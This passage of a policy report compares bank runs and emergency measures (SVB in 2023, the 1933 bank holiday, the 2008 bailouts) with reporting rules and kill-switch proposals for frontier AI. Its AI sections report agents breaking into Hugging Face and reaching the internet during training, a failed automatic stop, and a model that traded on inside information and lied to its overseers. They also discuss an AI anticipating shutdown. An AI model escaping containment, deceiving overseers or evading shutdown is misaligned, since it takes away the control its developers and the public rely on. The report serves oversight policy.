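| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
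| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act | Duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office |

A voluntary EU code of practice gives more exact deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

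Only California's 24-hour rule guarantees a report within a day, and it covers only threats of death or serious injury. The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. If a developer took nine days to find out, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and then used the five days that the EU code allows for a security breach, the AI Office would hear about the breach two weeks after it began. California might not hear about it at all, because its law mostly covers incidents that injure someone or cause a catastrophe, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

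Victims must report faster under EU cybersecurity rules, which require operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. In a fast-moving emergency, a government may therefore hear first from a hospital or power company that does not know which model is attacking it. The government would then need its own contacts at the AI companies to find out.

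## Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023: a run measured in hours

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed less than two days after its first alarming announcement. New York's law will give AI developers longer than that to report an incident.

SVB was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, and its customers were mostly technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. As investors poured money into start-ups, the bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2022 to $212 billion. It put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when the Fed raised interest rates. Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort*, report that SVB valued its main bond portfolio at $91.3 billion at the end of 2022, when the bonds would have sold for only $76.2 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave out this loss as long as it meant to hold the bonds to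 maturity. The loss was almost as large as the bank's equity of about $16 billion.

### From Wednesday evening to Monday

All times are Eastern.

| March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8, evening | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on selling $21 billion of other bonds, and a plan to raise $2.25 billion from investors |
| Thursday 9, about 9 a.m. | Tweets that mention SVB's stock ticker jump |
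| Thursday, 3 p.m. | The Fed's board in Washington reportedly learns of the run |
| Thursday, 7 p.m. | The Fed's system for transferring collateral closes |
| Friday 10, 11:15 a.m. | California's bank regulator closes SVB and appoints the FDIC to manage what is left |
| Friday, just before noon | The FDIC announces the closure |
| Sunday 12, afternoon | New York's regulator closes Signature Bank |
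| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | The Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announce that all depositors at both banks will get their money |
| Monday 13 | The two banks reopen under FDIC control; 19 others suffer runs |

The share sale was supposed to cover the loss from the bond sale, but Semafor reports that the document with its terms did not come out until Thursday morning. By the end of that day, customers had asked for $42 billion, a quarter of SVB's deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank told supervisors overnight that it expected to lose more than $100 billion in deposits on Friday. Earlier runs were much slower. Continental Illinois lost 30% of its deposits in ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost 10% in 16 days in 2008.

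### Why the run was so fast

About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, against an average of 41% at other large banks. Its ten largest depositors held an average of $1.3 billion each. Many customers knew one another. Venture capital firms told their portfolio companies to withdraw, and founders passed the warning around in group chats, so many customers could see what others were doing instead of having to guess, as depositors do in Diamond's model.

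Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that the third of US banks with the most exposure to Twitter before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than the rest. Bond losses and uninsured deposits do not explain the difference. Two of the same researchers, Cookson and Schiller (2023), note in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* that tweets using the bank's stock ticker rose about two and a half hours before tweets using its name, which suggests that investors raised the alarm first.

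However, share prices are an imperfect guide to withdrawals. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential records of payments between banks. They compared each bank's daily net payments with its own record over the previous year, and counted an outflow more than five standard deviations beyond the average as a run. By this measure 22 banks suffered runs, including only nine of the 30 whose shares fell by more than 20% over those four days. The Twitter study is therefore good evidence that social media frightened shareholders, but weaker evidence that it caused withdrawals.

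The payments data also cast doubt on the idea that banking apps caused the runs. On the days of the runs, the value of payments leaving the affected banks more than tripled, while the number of payments rose by only about a fifth, so a few large customers withdrew most of the money. Activity on the system that handles smaller payments was almost normal. Large customers had been able to move money by wire since at least the run on Continental Illinois. The change by 2023 was probably that news reached them faster.

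Weak banks were more likely to suffer runs, but weakness only partly explains which banks did. Nine of the 22 banks that had runs were not in the worst tenth for cash, capital, uninsured deposits or bond losses, while 37 banks in the worst tenth on at least two of these measures had no run. Publicly traded banks were about seven times as likely as private banks to suffer a run, perhaps because all depositors can see a share price fall at the same time and infer that others are worried. News of SVB's closure had a similar effect. The banks that suffered runs on Friday sent about 90% of that day's payments, by value, after noon.

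### Collateral in the wrong place

SVB owned tens of billions of dollars of bonds that the Fed would accept as collateral. It spent Thursday trying to borrow against them but ended the day $958 million short of cash.

SVB first asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, one of the regional lenders that banks usually try before the Fed, for $20 billion. SVB had already pledged enough collateral there, but the Home Loan Bank raises money by selling its own debt, and it said it had too little time left that day to sell so much. SVB then asked it to transfer the collateral to the Fed, where SVB had only $5.3 billion pledged at the end of 2022. The Home Loan Bank could not work out in time how much collateral it needed to keep against its existing loans.

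SVB next turned to BNY Mellon, which held other bonds on its behalf. BNY Mellon agreed to send $20 billion of them to the Fed, even though its own deadline had passed. But the Fed wanted a test transfer first, and there was no time for one before it closed at 7 p.m. It refused to stay open longer for SVB, though it did extend its hours for Signature. SVB's bonds arrived on Friday morning, when it needed about five times as much.

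Scott and Kortje argue that SVB might have survived if the Fed had been willing to lend more. They estimate that SVB needed $101 billion to meet all the withdrawals. Even if the Fed had valued SVB's bonds at 8% below the market price and its loans at half their book value, the bank would have had $106.9 billion of collateral. That margin is thin, because SVB had already borrowed about $13 billion from the Home Loan Bank against some of its assets. But halving the value of the loans may be too harsh, since the bank that bought them later that month got a discount of about 22%.

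Yet a 22% discount on the loans comes to about $16 billion. Together with the hidden loss on the bonds, that is nearly twice SVB's equity. So SVB was solvent on its books but insolvent at the prices buyers would pay that month. Scott and Kortje point out that buyers had little time to value the loans, which may have pushed the price down. The Fed would have had to judge overnight how much of the discount was due to panic.

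Borrowing worked for other banks. Nearly all the survivors borrowed from Home Loan Banks, and some borrowed heavily from the Fed, instead of selling bonds at a loss. But none of them faced withdrawals on SVB's scale.

### The weekend tools

The closure stopped withdrawals from SVB and gave officials until Monday morning to protect its depositors. To do so, they used the systemic risk exception.

1. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so it cannot use the fund to repay deposits above $250,000.
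2. At least two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend suspending that rule because following it would seriously damage the economy or the financial system.
3. The Treasury secretary approves, after consulting the president.
4. The FDIC can then protect every depositor, and the banking industry repays any loss to the fund through a special charge.

The FDIC moved all of SVB's and Signature's deposits into two temporary banks, which opened on Monday. The Fed lent these banks about $179 billion so that customers could withdraw their money.

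The protection did not cover depositors at banks that were still open, who could still run. Since 2010 the FDIC has been able to use the exception only for banks that have already failed, and a wider guarantee needs a vote in Congress. On Monday morning President Biden told Americans, "Your deposits are safe" (Good Morning America, *A timeline of the Silicon Valley Bank collapse*), but 19 banks suffered runs that day. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that some depositors may run even if they expect to be fully insured. A simpler explanation is that the FDIC had guaranteed nothing above the usual limit at those banks.

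The Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program for banks that were still open, using Section 13(3) with the Treasury's approval and up to $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. If a bank owned a bond that would repay $100 at maturity but would sell for only $83 now, an ordinary Fed loan against it could not exceed $83, but the new program lent the full $100 for up to a year. Because the loan exceeded the collateral's market value, the Fed or the Treasury could have lost money if the bank had failed.

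The Fed's new lending programme lent only $11.9 billion in its first week, though its announcement may have reassured depositors. Most of the cash came from the Fed's ordinary loans to banks, which rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion on 15 March, according to Brookings. After SVB failed, the Fed also stopped valuing government bonds pledged for these loans below their market price.

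### The cost and the supervisors' mistakes

The rescue came too late for First Republic, a bank for wealthy customers that lost more than $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter of 2023. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it, and it borrowed up to $109 billion from the Fed. Regulators seized it on 1 May and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase. The three failures cost the FDIC's fund about $38 billion. Of that, $16.3 billion went to protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature, and the FDIC is recovering this amount from banks with large uninsured deposits.

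The Fed's April 2023 review of its own supervision found that SVB's board and managers failed to manage the bank's risks, and that supervisors did too little about the weaknesses they found (Federal Reserve, 2023). *Key Takeaways* adds that the bank did not face stricter rules while it was growing fastest. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory in one letter while listing concerns that could have justified a lower rating. Staff did not raise SVB's interest rate risk with the Fed's board until mid-February 2023, about three weeks before the run.

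Depositors did not behave as if the rescue had made them safe. First Republic's customers kept leaving for weeks after the announcement. In a June 2026 revision of their study, Cipriani and colleagues find that the surviving banks eventually replaced lost uninsured deposits with insured ones, and had to pay more interest to get them. Still, no uninsured depositor lost money at any of the three banks, so it is hard to dismiss the common objection that uninsured deposits now look guaranteed and large depositors have little reason to avoid risky banks. Large depositors seem to have treated a rescue as likely but not certain, which may be the worst combination because they can expect help if their bank fails but still have a reason to leave first.

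### From days to minutes

People made the decision to run on SVB, and Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada expect AI to make such decisions much faster. Their theoretical model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) implies that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses in finance.

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) explains how a bank decides whether to run. When a shock hits, the bank must either stay in the market or run, by selling risky assets and withdrawing its money. Staying is better if the shock passes. If it becomes a crisis, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. When Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5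 billion (Danielsson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Some banks already use AI heavily to manage their cash. Their systems often learn from similar data, and many will probably come from the same few suppliers, so they are likely to make the same decision at about the same time. If they all stay, they absorb the shock and markets look calmer than before, so regulators who see mostly calm periods may conclude that AI has made finance safer. But a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours if the systems all run.

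The systems would also consider the central bank's likely response. Suppose a bank loses $1 million if it runs from a false alarm, and $50 million if it stays in a real crisis. If *p* is the probability of a crisis, the bank should run when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 2%. If it expects the central bank to prevent nine-tenths of the loss from staying, it should run only when *p* is above about 17%. If it expects help to arrive too late, the threshold stays at about 2%. Expecting the central bank to react too slowly can therefore make a crisis more likely.

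Danielsson and Uthemann recommend triggered facilities, which provide emergency support automatically when a preset condition is met. A central bank might lend to banks, and perhaps to other large firms, once certain market indicators crossed a threshold, against collateral and on terms agreed beforehand. They also want direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms. A central bank could use these links to test how firms' systems would react to falling prices or a planned rescue, and whether they would all sell at once.

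The argument that AI would make runs faster is still a forecast, based on a model and on banks' incentives. SVB supports one part of it, because depositors with similar interests who watched the same news ran faster than any before them. It also shows how much a rescue can depend on slow procedures. Better preparation could have removed the delays in moving SVB's collateral, without any use of AI. Officials also had a weekend to work in, which they might not have if large payments could be made at any hour.

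#### Triggers that fire wrongly or invite gaming

The runs of March 2023 provide a rough test of automatic triggers. A rule that offered loans to every bank whose shares fell by more than 20% would have picked out 30 banks, 21 of which had no run. It would also have missed 13 of the 22 banks that had one. A trigger based on payments would have done better, but it too would have given false alarms. In the year before the crisis, Cipriani and colleagues found outflows large enough to count as a run on just under 0.2% of bank-days (one bank on one day). Across their 663 banks, that could mean about 300 alarms a year, or more than one per working day on average.

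A false alarm that leads only to the offer of a well-secured loan does little damage, but it could do a lot if depositors heard about it and took it as a sign that the bank was failing. One way to prevent this is to lend to many banks at once, much as eight big banks borrowed together in March 2020 to avoid stigma.

Firms could also exploit a trigger they knew about, by taking more risk because help was certain or by pushing an indicator over the threshold. Danielsson himself warns that fixed rules make unusually good targets for AI. Banks can also exploit emergency lending that has no trigger. Scott and Kortje say the data suggest that some used the Bank Term Funding Program to make easy profits until the Fed changed its terms in January 2024. Strict collateral rules and Bagehot's high interest rate would make this less attractive, though a high rate would also deter some banks that needed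 the money.

Another weakness of the proposed links between AI systems is that a bank's system might give false answers. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which an AI model, told to obey securities law and maximise profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Even honest answers might be wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that financial crises are too rare and too different from one another for machines to learn from them easily. A central bank's own AI would have the same problem, which is a reason to keep triggered facilities simple and to have people make any decision that the central bank could not easily undo.

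The same test applies to triggers in an AI emergency. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause an activity after a severe alert is close to a triggered facility, and a false alarm wastes only some research time. Automatically cutting off a model that hospitals or banks rely on would be far riskier. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) warns that once financial firms depend on AI, shutting it down might cause more disruption than leaving it running.

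## Stopping everything at once: the 1933 bank holiday and shutdown orders for AI

In March 1933 the US government closed every bank in the country for a week. Nobody could withdraw, deposit or transfer money. This "bank holiday" is the nearest thing in financial history to a shutdown order for AI, and it ended the worst banking panic in the country's history. Over the previous three weeks, individual states had closed their banks at different times, which had made the panic worse.

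### How state closures spread the panic

Michigan's governor closed the state's banks on 14 February 1933 to keep one of them, the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit, from failing. Henry Ford, the bank's largest depositor, and the Treasury could not agree on a rescue. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that the closure caused a panic instead of preventing one, because people elsewhere took it as proof that banks were unsafe. The public's cash holdings rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March, with almost all of the increase coming after Michigan acted.

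Depositors in other states also had a practical reason to withdraw quickly. In the example of the bank with 100 depositors, a depositor who waits earns about 5 cents on the dollar. Suppose being locked out would cost him 50 cents on the dollar, perhaps because he could not pay his workers. Waiting then makes sense only if he thinks the chance of a closure is below 10%. So a rumour of a closure can start a run on a sound bank, and each state that closed its banks made the rumour more believable in the states that had not.

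Ohio's governor announced on 17 February 1933 that he saw no occasion for a bank holiday. Six days later Indiana's governor denied reports of one, but by early March about half of the state's banks were letting customers withdraw only 5% of their money. Maryland's governor said that nothing justified the withdrawals from Baltimore's banks, then closed the banks. By the evening of 4 March every state had some restrictions on banking. In an Associated Press count that Silber cites, which includes the District of Columbia, banks were closed in 28 places, some or most were closed in ten, and withdrawals were limited in 11.

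Only the president could close banks everywhere. George Harrison, who ran the New York Fed, had asked for a national holiday at the start of March because his bank was running out of gold. The law required it to hold gold worth 40% of the notes it issued, and by 3 March it held only 24%. According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, Harrison at first opposed closing banks in New York alone because the New York Fed would still have had to pay out gold to foreigners, and banks in the rest of the country could not function without New York's. But President Herbert Hoover refused to meet the officials who wanted to discuss the crisis, and the advisers of Franklin Roosevelt, who was about to succeed him, were content to wait. New York closed its banks on 4 March, the day Roosevelt took office.

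Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, stresses this international side of the crisis more than most historians do. If he is right, Michigan's closure explains less of the panic. But the loss of gold supports Harrison's argument that a state could not solve the problem alone.

### A closure first, and a law three days later

Roosevelt closed the banks at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, 36 hours after his inauguration. He could move so fast partly because Treasury and Fed officials had already drafted a proclamation for Hoover. Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the president regulate foreign exchange and the hoarding of gold and currency. This legal basis was doubtful because Congress seemed to have meant the act only for wartime.

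Congress met on Thursday 9 March and fixed the legal problem the same day. According to HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023), the House passed the Emergency Banking Act at 4 p.m. after an hour of debate, the Senate passed it by 7:30, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. He had been correcting the draft until noon, which left no time to print copies, so no member of Congress had read it. The Act retroactively approved the holiday and gave the president broad control over banks in an emergency. In 1962 a federal court held that the 1917 law had not authorised the holiday, but that the 1933 Act had supplied the missing authority.

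The Act also gave officials ways to reopen the banks safely. They could put someone in charge of a weak bank to protect its assets, and a federal lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, could buy shares in banks that needed capital. The Fed could issue emergency currency against a bank's sound assets without holding gold to back it.

Officials sorted the banks into three classes. Class A banks were solvent and could reopen at once, Class B banks might reopen after a reorganisation, and Class C banks would never reopen. The sorting was hasty, as Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023) show in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*. Francis Awalt, the acting head of the agency that supervised national banks, did not ask his examiners to start until 8 March, five days before the first banks reopened, and they worked from old examination reports. He first estimated that only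 about 2,500 national banks had enough cash to pay everyone who might ask for it. With the Fed's new lending powers, his estimate rose to about 5,300.

Awalt also wanted every community to have a working bank where possible, and regulators reopened some weak banks because payments had to restart. Jesse Jones, who headed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, later admitted that "a great many unsound banks were allowed to resume business."

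The regional Federal Reserve Bank had to agree to each national bank's reopening, because it would have to lend to that bank if depositors ran again. The Reserve Banks were nervous about losing money on such loans. On 11 March Roosevelt's Treasury secretary sent the New York Fed a telegram in which the president promised to ask Congress to cover any losses.

Roosevelt explained the plan to the public the next evening in a 15-minute radio address. He said that only sound banks would reopen and that money would be safer in them than under a mattress. Banks in the 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank would open on Monday, those in about 250 other large towns and cities on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday. He assured listeners that banks opening later were in exactly the same condition as those opening on Monday.

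### Why the money came back

On Monday people lined up to deposit money at the banks. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, or two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn since early February. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index closed 15.34% above its 3 March level, the largest one-day rise on record.

Silber checks whether the rise in share prices could have been chance. Prices at the time typically moved about 2.5% a day, so a typical move over the eight trading days between the two prices would be 2.5% × √8, or about 7%. The actual rise was about twice that, which chance alone would produce less than one time in 20. But the rise reflects all the news of those 12 days, including Roosevelt's new powers over gold. Some economists, such as Wigmore, credit the recovery in share prices that year to Roosevelt's later decision to let the dollar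 fall.

In Silber's view, the holiday worked because the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks. The *New York Times* reported that some bankers read the law as a moral guarantee, if not an official one. Closing the bank in the example for a week saves it from selling $110 of loans for $70, but it does not change what the depositors expect of one another, so they could resume the run when it reopens. If the Fed will lend the bank $100 against those loans, the bank can pay every depositor, and nobody has a reason to run.

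Jaremski and colleagues think people responded more to the order in which banks reopened. They collected accounts and reopening dates for US commercial banks. Of the 16,790 in business when the holiday began, 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of March, most of them in the first week. Despite Roosevelt's assurance, depositors treated a late reopening as a sign of weakness. A bank that fully reopened in March had about 15% more assets in July than a similar bank that reopened between April and June. Even the late banks with the strongest accounts attracted less money than early banks with the weakest. The effect lasted for years, but they argue that a general guarantee should have made the differences fade quickly.

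That evidence compares banks, so it explains which ones people chose but cannot explain why they stopped hoarding cash. The guarantee may have brought the money back into the banking system, with the reopening dates determining which banks received it. People may also have avoided banks that reopened late simply because those banks had kept their money locked up for longer.

A bank's reopening date was a poor guide to its health. Statistical models based on banks' accounts and local conditions predicted about 76% of the reopening decisions correctly, but guessing that every bank would reopen in March would have been right 69% of the time. Some of the decisions that the models got wrong were sensible. All the models predicted an early reopening for Harriman National Bank in New York, but regulators kept it closed, and its president was convicted of fraud the next year. Regulators' errors did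 little measurable harm outside banking. Counties whose banks reopened slowly lost deposits to other counties, but their economies recovered just as fast.

### What made the pause work

The national holiday succeeded where the state closures had failed, largely because it covered every bank. With all of them closed, depositors gained nothing by rushing to withdraw their money, and no state could alarm depositors in neighbouring states by closing its banks first.

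People also soon learned how the bank holiday would end. Roosevelt's first proclamation ran only until Thursday 9 March. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* records that he extended the holiday that day "until further proclamation by the President". It then had no end date until the radio address three days later, which told people when banks in their area could expect to open. The missed deadline did not revive the panic, so a believable timetable seems to have mattered more than keeping to the original date.

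The closure would have achieved little if officials had not used the week to change the banks' position. They sorted the banks crudely but also promised Fed lending, so a mistake about one bank was unlikely to start another run. Almost 4,000 banks stayed closed for good or had to reorganise before reopening.

Americans managed without banks for a week because they found substitutes. Shops extended credit, and 28 traffic offenders in the Bronx served one-day sentences to avoid spending their cash on fines. These arrangements would have been much harder to sustain for a month, and a hospital that loses the software it uses to treat patients may not have a substitute for even a day.

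### Who could order an AI model to stop

The US government has already caused the shutdown of two AI models, using a law meant for something else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit security flaws. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

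Like Roosevelt when he used the Trading with the Enemy Act, the officials behind the 2026 order needed to act and used the nearest power available. That power fit poorly, so an order about foreigners also cut off every American customer. The episode did show that a company can withdraw a model from all its customers when the government acts.

Politicians have since proposed powers designed for this purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave companies in control of the switch,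 as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The table lists both proposals with three other measures.

| Measure | What it provides for | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, in emergencies such as a loss of control | The secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
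| AI Emergency Button Act | A means of shutting down AI systems | The companies | Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Blocking the release of certain models judged unsafe | The federal government; the company could challenge the decision in federal court | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" | The federal government, with a promise of due process | Outline published on 19 November 2026; sponsors still writing the bill |
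| California executive order | Work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular checks that it works | State officials lead the work | Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 18 September 2026 |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate terms. They apply to a model's release, so they would help least in an emergency, when the model is usually already running. All the federal measures were still proposals in late November. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained at the time that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

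The House and Senate bills differ on who should control a shutdown. A company knows its own systems and can act without waiting for Washington, which favours Kennedy's approach. But stopping also delays the company's work and costs it money, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026 when they could have paused it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could still stop its own model at any time, and the secretary would need to step in only if it did not, so most of the speed advantage would remain.

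Much of the House bill would depend on rules that do not yet exist. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US computer networks, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. If the agency defined those incidents too narrowly, the secretary could face an emergency the law does not cover and would have to stretch another power, as the Commerce Department did in June.

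Courts could also block a shutdown order. Congress approved the bank holiday within four days, and most of the legal argument came later, but a company that receives a shutdown order would probably immediately ask a judge to suspend it. The order could take effect at once but lapse after a few days unless a court confirms it. That would let officials act on incomplete evidence without letting them close a business indefinitely.

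### The failed stop of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI had to stop an AI agent on its own computers, and its automatic stop failed. The agent was supposed to have no internet access, but during training it sent questions to a public chatbot. Stan reports that an alert arrived about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but employees had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

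In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company went days without a relevant alert. This time it noticed the problem within 15 minutes, but most of that gain was lost because stopping took ten times as long as noticing. If this alert counted as severe, staff missed the 30-minute limit in the company's August rule by about two hours.

The circumstances were about as favourable as they could be. OpenAI owned the computers, nobody disputed its right to end the run, and no customers depended on the model because it was still in training. A government order would have taken longer, because officials would first have had to inform a cabinet secretary, consult two other officials and reach the right person at the company.

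The incident also shows a weakness in any law that only requires a company to have a switch. OpenAI might have satisfied such a law, because it had an automatic stop and expected it to work. California's order addresses this by directing officials to check regularly that the switch works. Fines may help less. The Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. If the larger fine were prorated by the hour, a delay of two and a half hours would cost at most about $2 million, which gives a large AI company little reason to make its stop work in minutes.

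### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice that summer and autumn. In late July it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company used the time to secure its research systems, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence from smaller runs that its models would behave as intended.

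The public learned of the pause only on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole industry would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

The second pause followed the failed stop and was much broader. OpenAI halted all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the security gap and carry out further attacks on its own system. The company also said it would never resume training the model involved. Training of other advanced models restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with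 internet blocked* (2026).

The second escape came within weeks of the restart, so OpenAI had evidently not found every weakness during the July pause. Regulators in 1933 had also reopened some unsound banks. Their mistakes mattered less because the Fed was ready to lend to weak banks, whereas OpenAI had to rely on catching the next escape quickly and stopping it.

OpenAI was right to set conditions instead of a date. Depositors needed to know when they would get their money, but waiting does not make an unsafe training system safe. A date is still useful as a deadline for review, since a company or government could otherwise leave a pause in place because nobody wanted to take responsibility for ending it.

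The company also decided for itself whether it had met its conditions. In 1933 a bank could not license itself to reopen. The Treasury wanted the regional Federal Reserve Banks to approve national banks because the Reserve Banks would have to support any bank they wrongly approved. A similar arrangement for AI would give the decision to an outside body that would be held responsible if the model escaped again.

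Neither pause stopped any other company. In banking, a partial closure did harm, as it did in Michigan. A partial pause in AI training doesn't do the same kind of harm, because a rival's model does not become more dangerous when OpenAI stops training. But the rival can catch up or pull ahead, so each company has a reason to keep its pauses short. This is the best argument for giving the government power to pause several companies at once.

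### Copies, dependence and partial shutdowns

Experts doubt that a shutdown switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world that are built to survive the failure of any one part, and a company may not control all of those centres, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Stan summarises. By contrast, Roosevelt could close almost 17,000 banks overnight because every bank had a known address.

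A developer can stop a model that customers reach through its service by refusing all requests, without having to find every machine. Anthropic withdrew its models this way in June. This method fails when the danger comes from agents inside the company's own network, as it did in September, or when thieves have copied the weights or the weights are already public.

Even an off switch that works may do harm where firms depend on the model, as Danielsson warns about finance. He adds that an AI system may anticipate an attempt to shut it down and adapt. Engineers could partly address this second problem by putting the switch where the model cannot reach it and testing it without notice, though they would have to repeat the tests as models became more capable.

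Officials could reduce the disruption with a partial shutdown, and the Kill Switch Act would let them slow a system without stopping it. In 1933, some states let banks reopen with limits on withdrawals. In Massachusetts, customers of these banks could at first take out only $10, for food, fuel and medicine. A government might likewise keep a model running for hospitals and emergency services while cutting off everyone else.

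This would suit an emergency in which some customers were misusing a model that otherwise worked properly. It would be dangerous if the model itself was out of control, because hospitals would be relying on the system that officials were trying to stop. It also requires the developer to know which accounts belong to hospitals, including those that use the model through another firm's software. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in June, and sorting customers by how badly they need a model would be harder. Developers could do much of that work beforehand by registering essential users and helping them arrange a substitute.

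## Small groups of deciders and how they were held to account

In a fast emergency, a few people will have to decide whether to use a government's shutdown order, however carefully it was drafted. In the autumn of 2008, Paulson at the Treasury, Bernanke at the Fed and Geithner at the New York Fed made most of the decisions. They acted faster than a larger group could have, but they took advice from a narrow circle, and outsiders needed years to find out what they had done.

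### Five votes out of five

Section 13(3) required at least five members of the Federal Reserve Board to vote in favour of an emergency loan, according to the text in ThinkAdvisor's *USA To Acquire AIG (With Updates)* (2008). Two of the Board's seven seats were empty in autumn 2008, so all five governors had to agree. In March of that year, when one governor was travelling, the other four had approved the Bear Stearns loan under an exception for emergencies.

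Because of the empty seats, a rule meant to ensure broad agreement could fail if one governor was unreachable, for example on a plane. If officials can reach any given governor within the hour 95% of the time, they can reach all five members of a five-member board only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but at least five members of a full seven-member board more than 99% of the time.

The five governors approved the $85 billion loan to AIG on 16 September. According to minutes of the Federal Reserve Board (2008), they discussed how AIG's collapse would affect markets, what the Treasury thought, and how the case compared with other recent ones. They agreed that lending was "the best alternative available", but the minutes do not list the alternatives. Between 14 and 28 September the same five people also accepted riskier collateral from securities dealers, set up the lending programme for money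 market funds, let Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley become bank holding companies, and backed special protection for Wachovia. The minutes record no votes against any of these decisions.

Congress had no vote on the AIG loan. Bernanke recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and Paulson explained the loan to congressional leaders that night. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, thanked them and said, "This is your call and your responsibility."

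The three officials were also overstretched. Over the previous weekend they had tried to save Lehman, Merrill Lynch and AIG at once, while Bernanke prepared for Tuesday's interest rate meeting. City AM's *US watchdog panel slams AIG bailout* reports that the Congressional Oversight Panel later criticised the New York Fed for leaving the search for a private AIG rescue to JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, which the panel said had severe conflicts of interest. When the search failed, the New York Fed had no terms of its own ready, so it largely adopted the draft for the private deal, with an interest rate above 11% and a stake of about 80%. It raised the loan from $75 billion to $85 billion.

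### Nine bank chiefs on 13 October 2008

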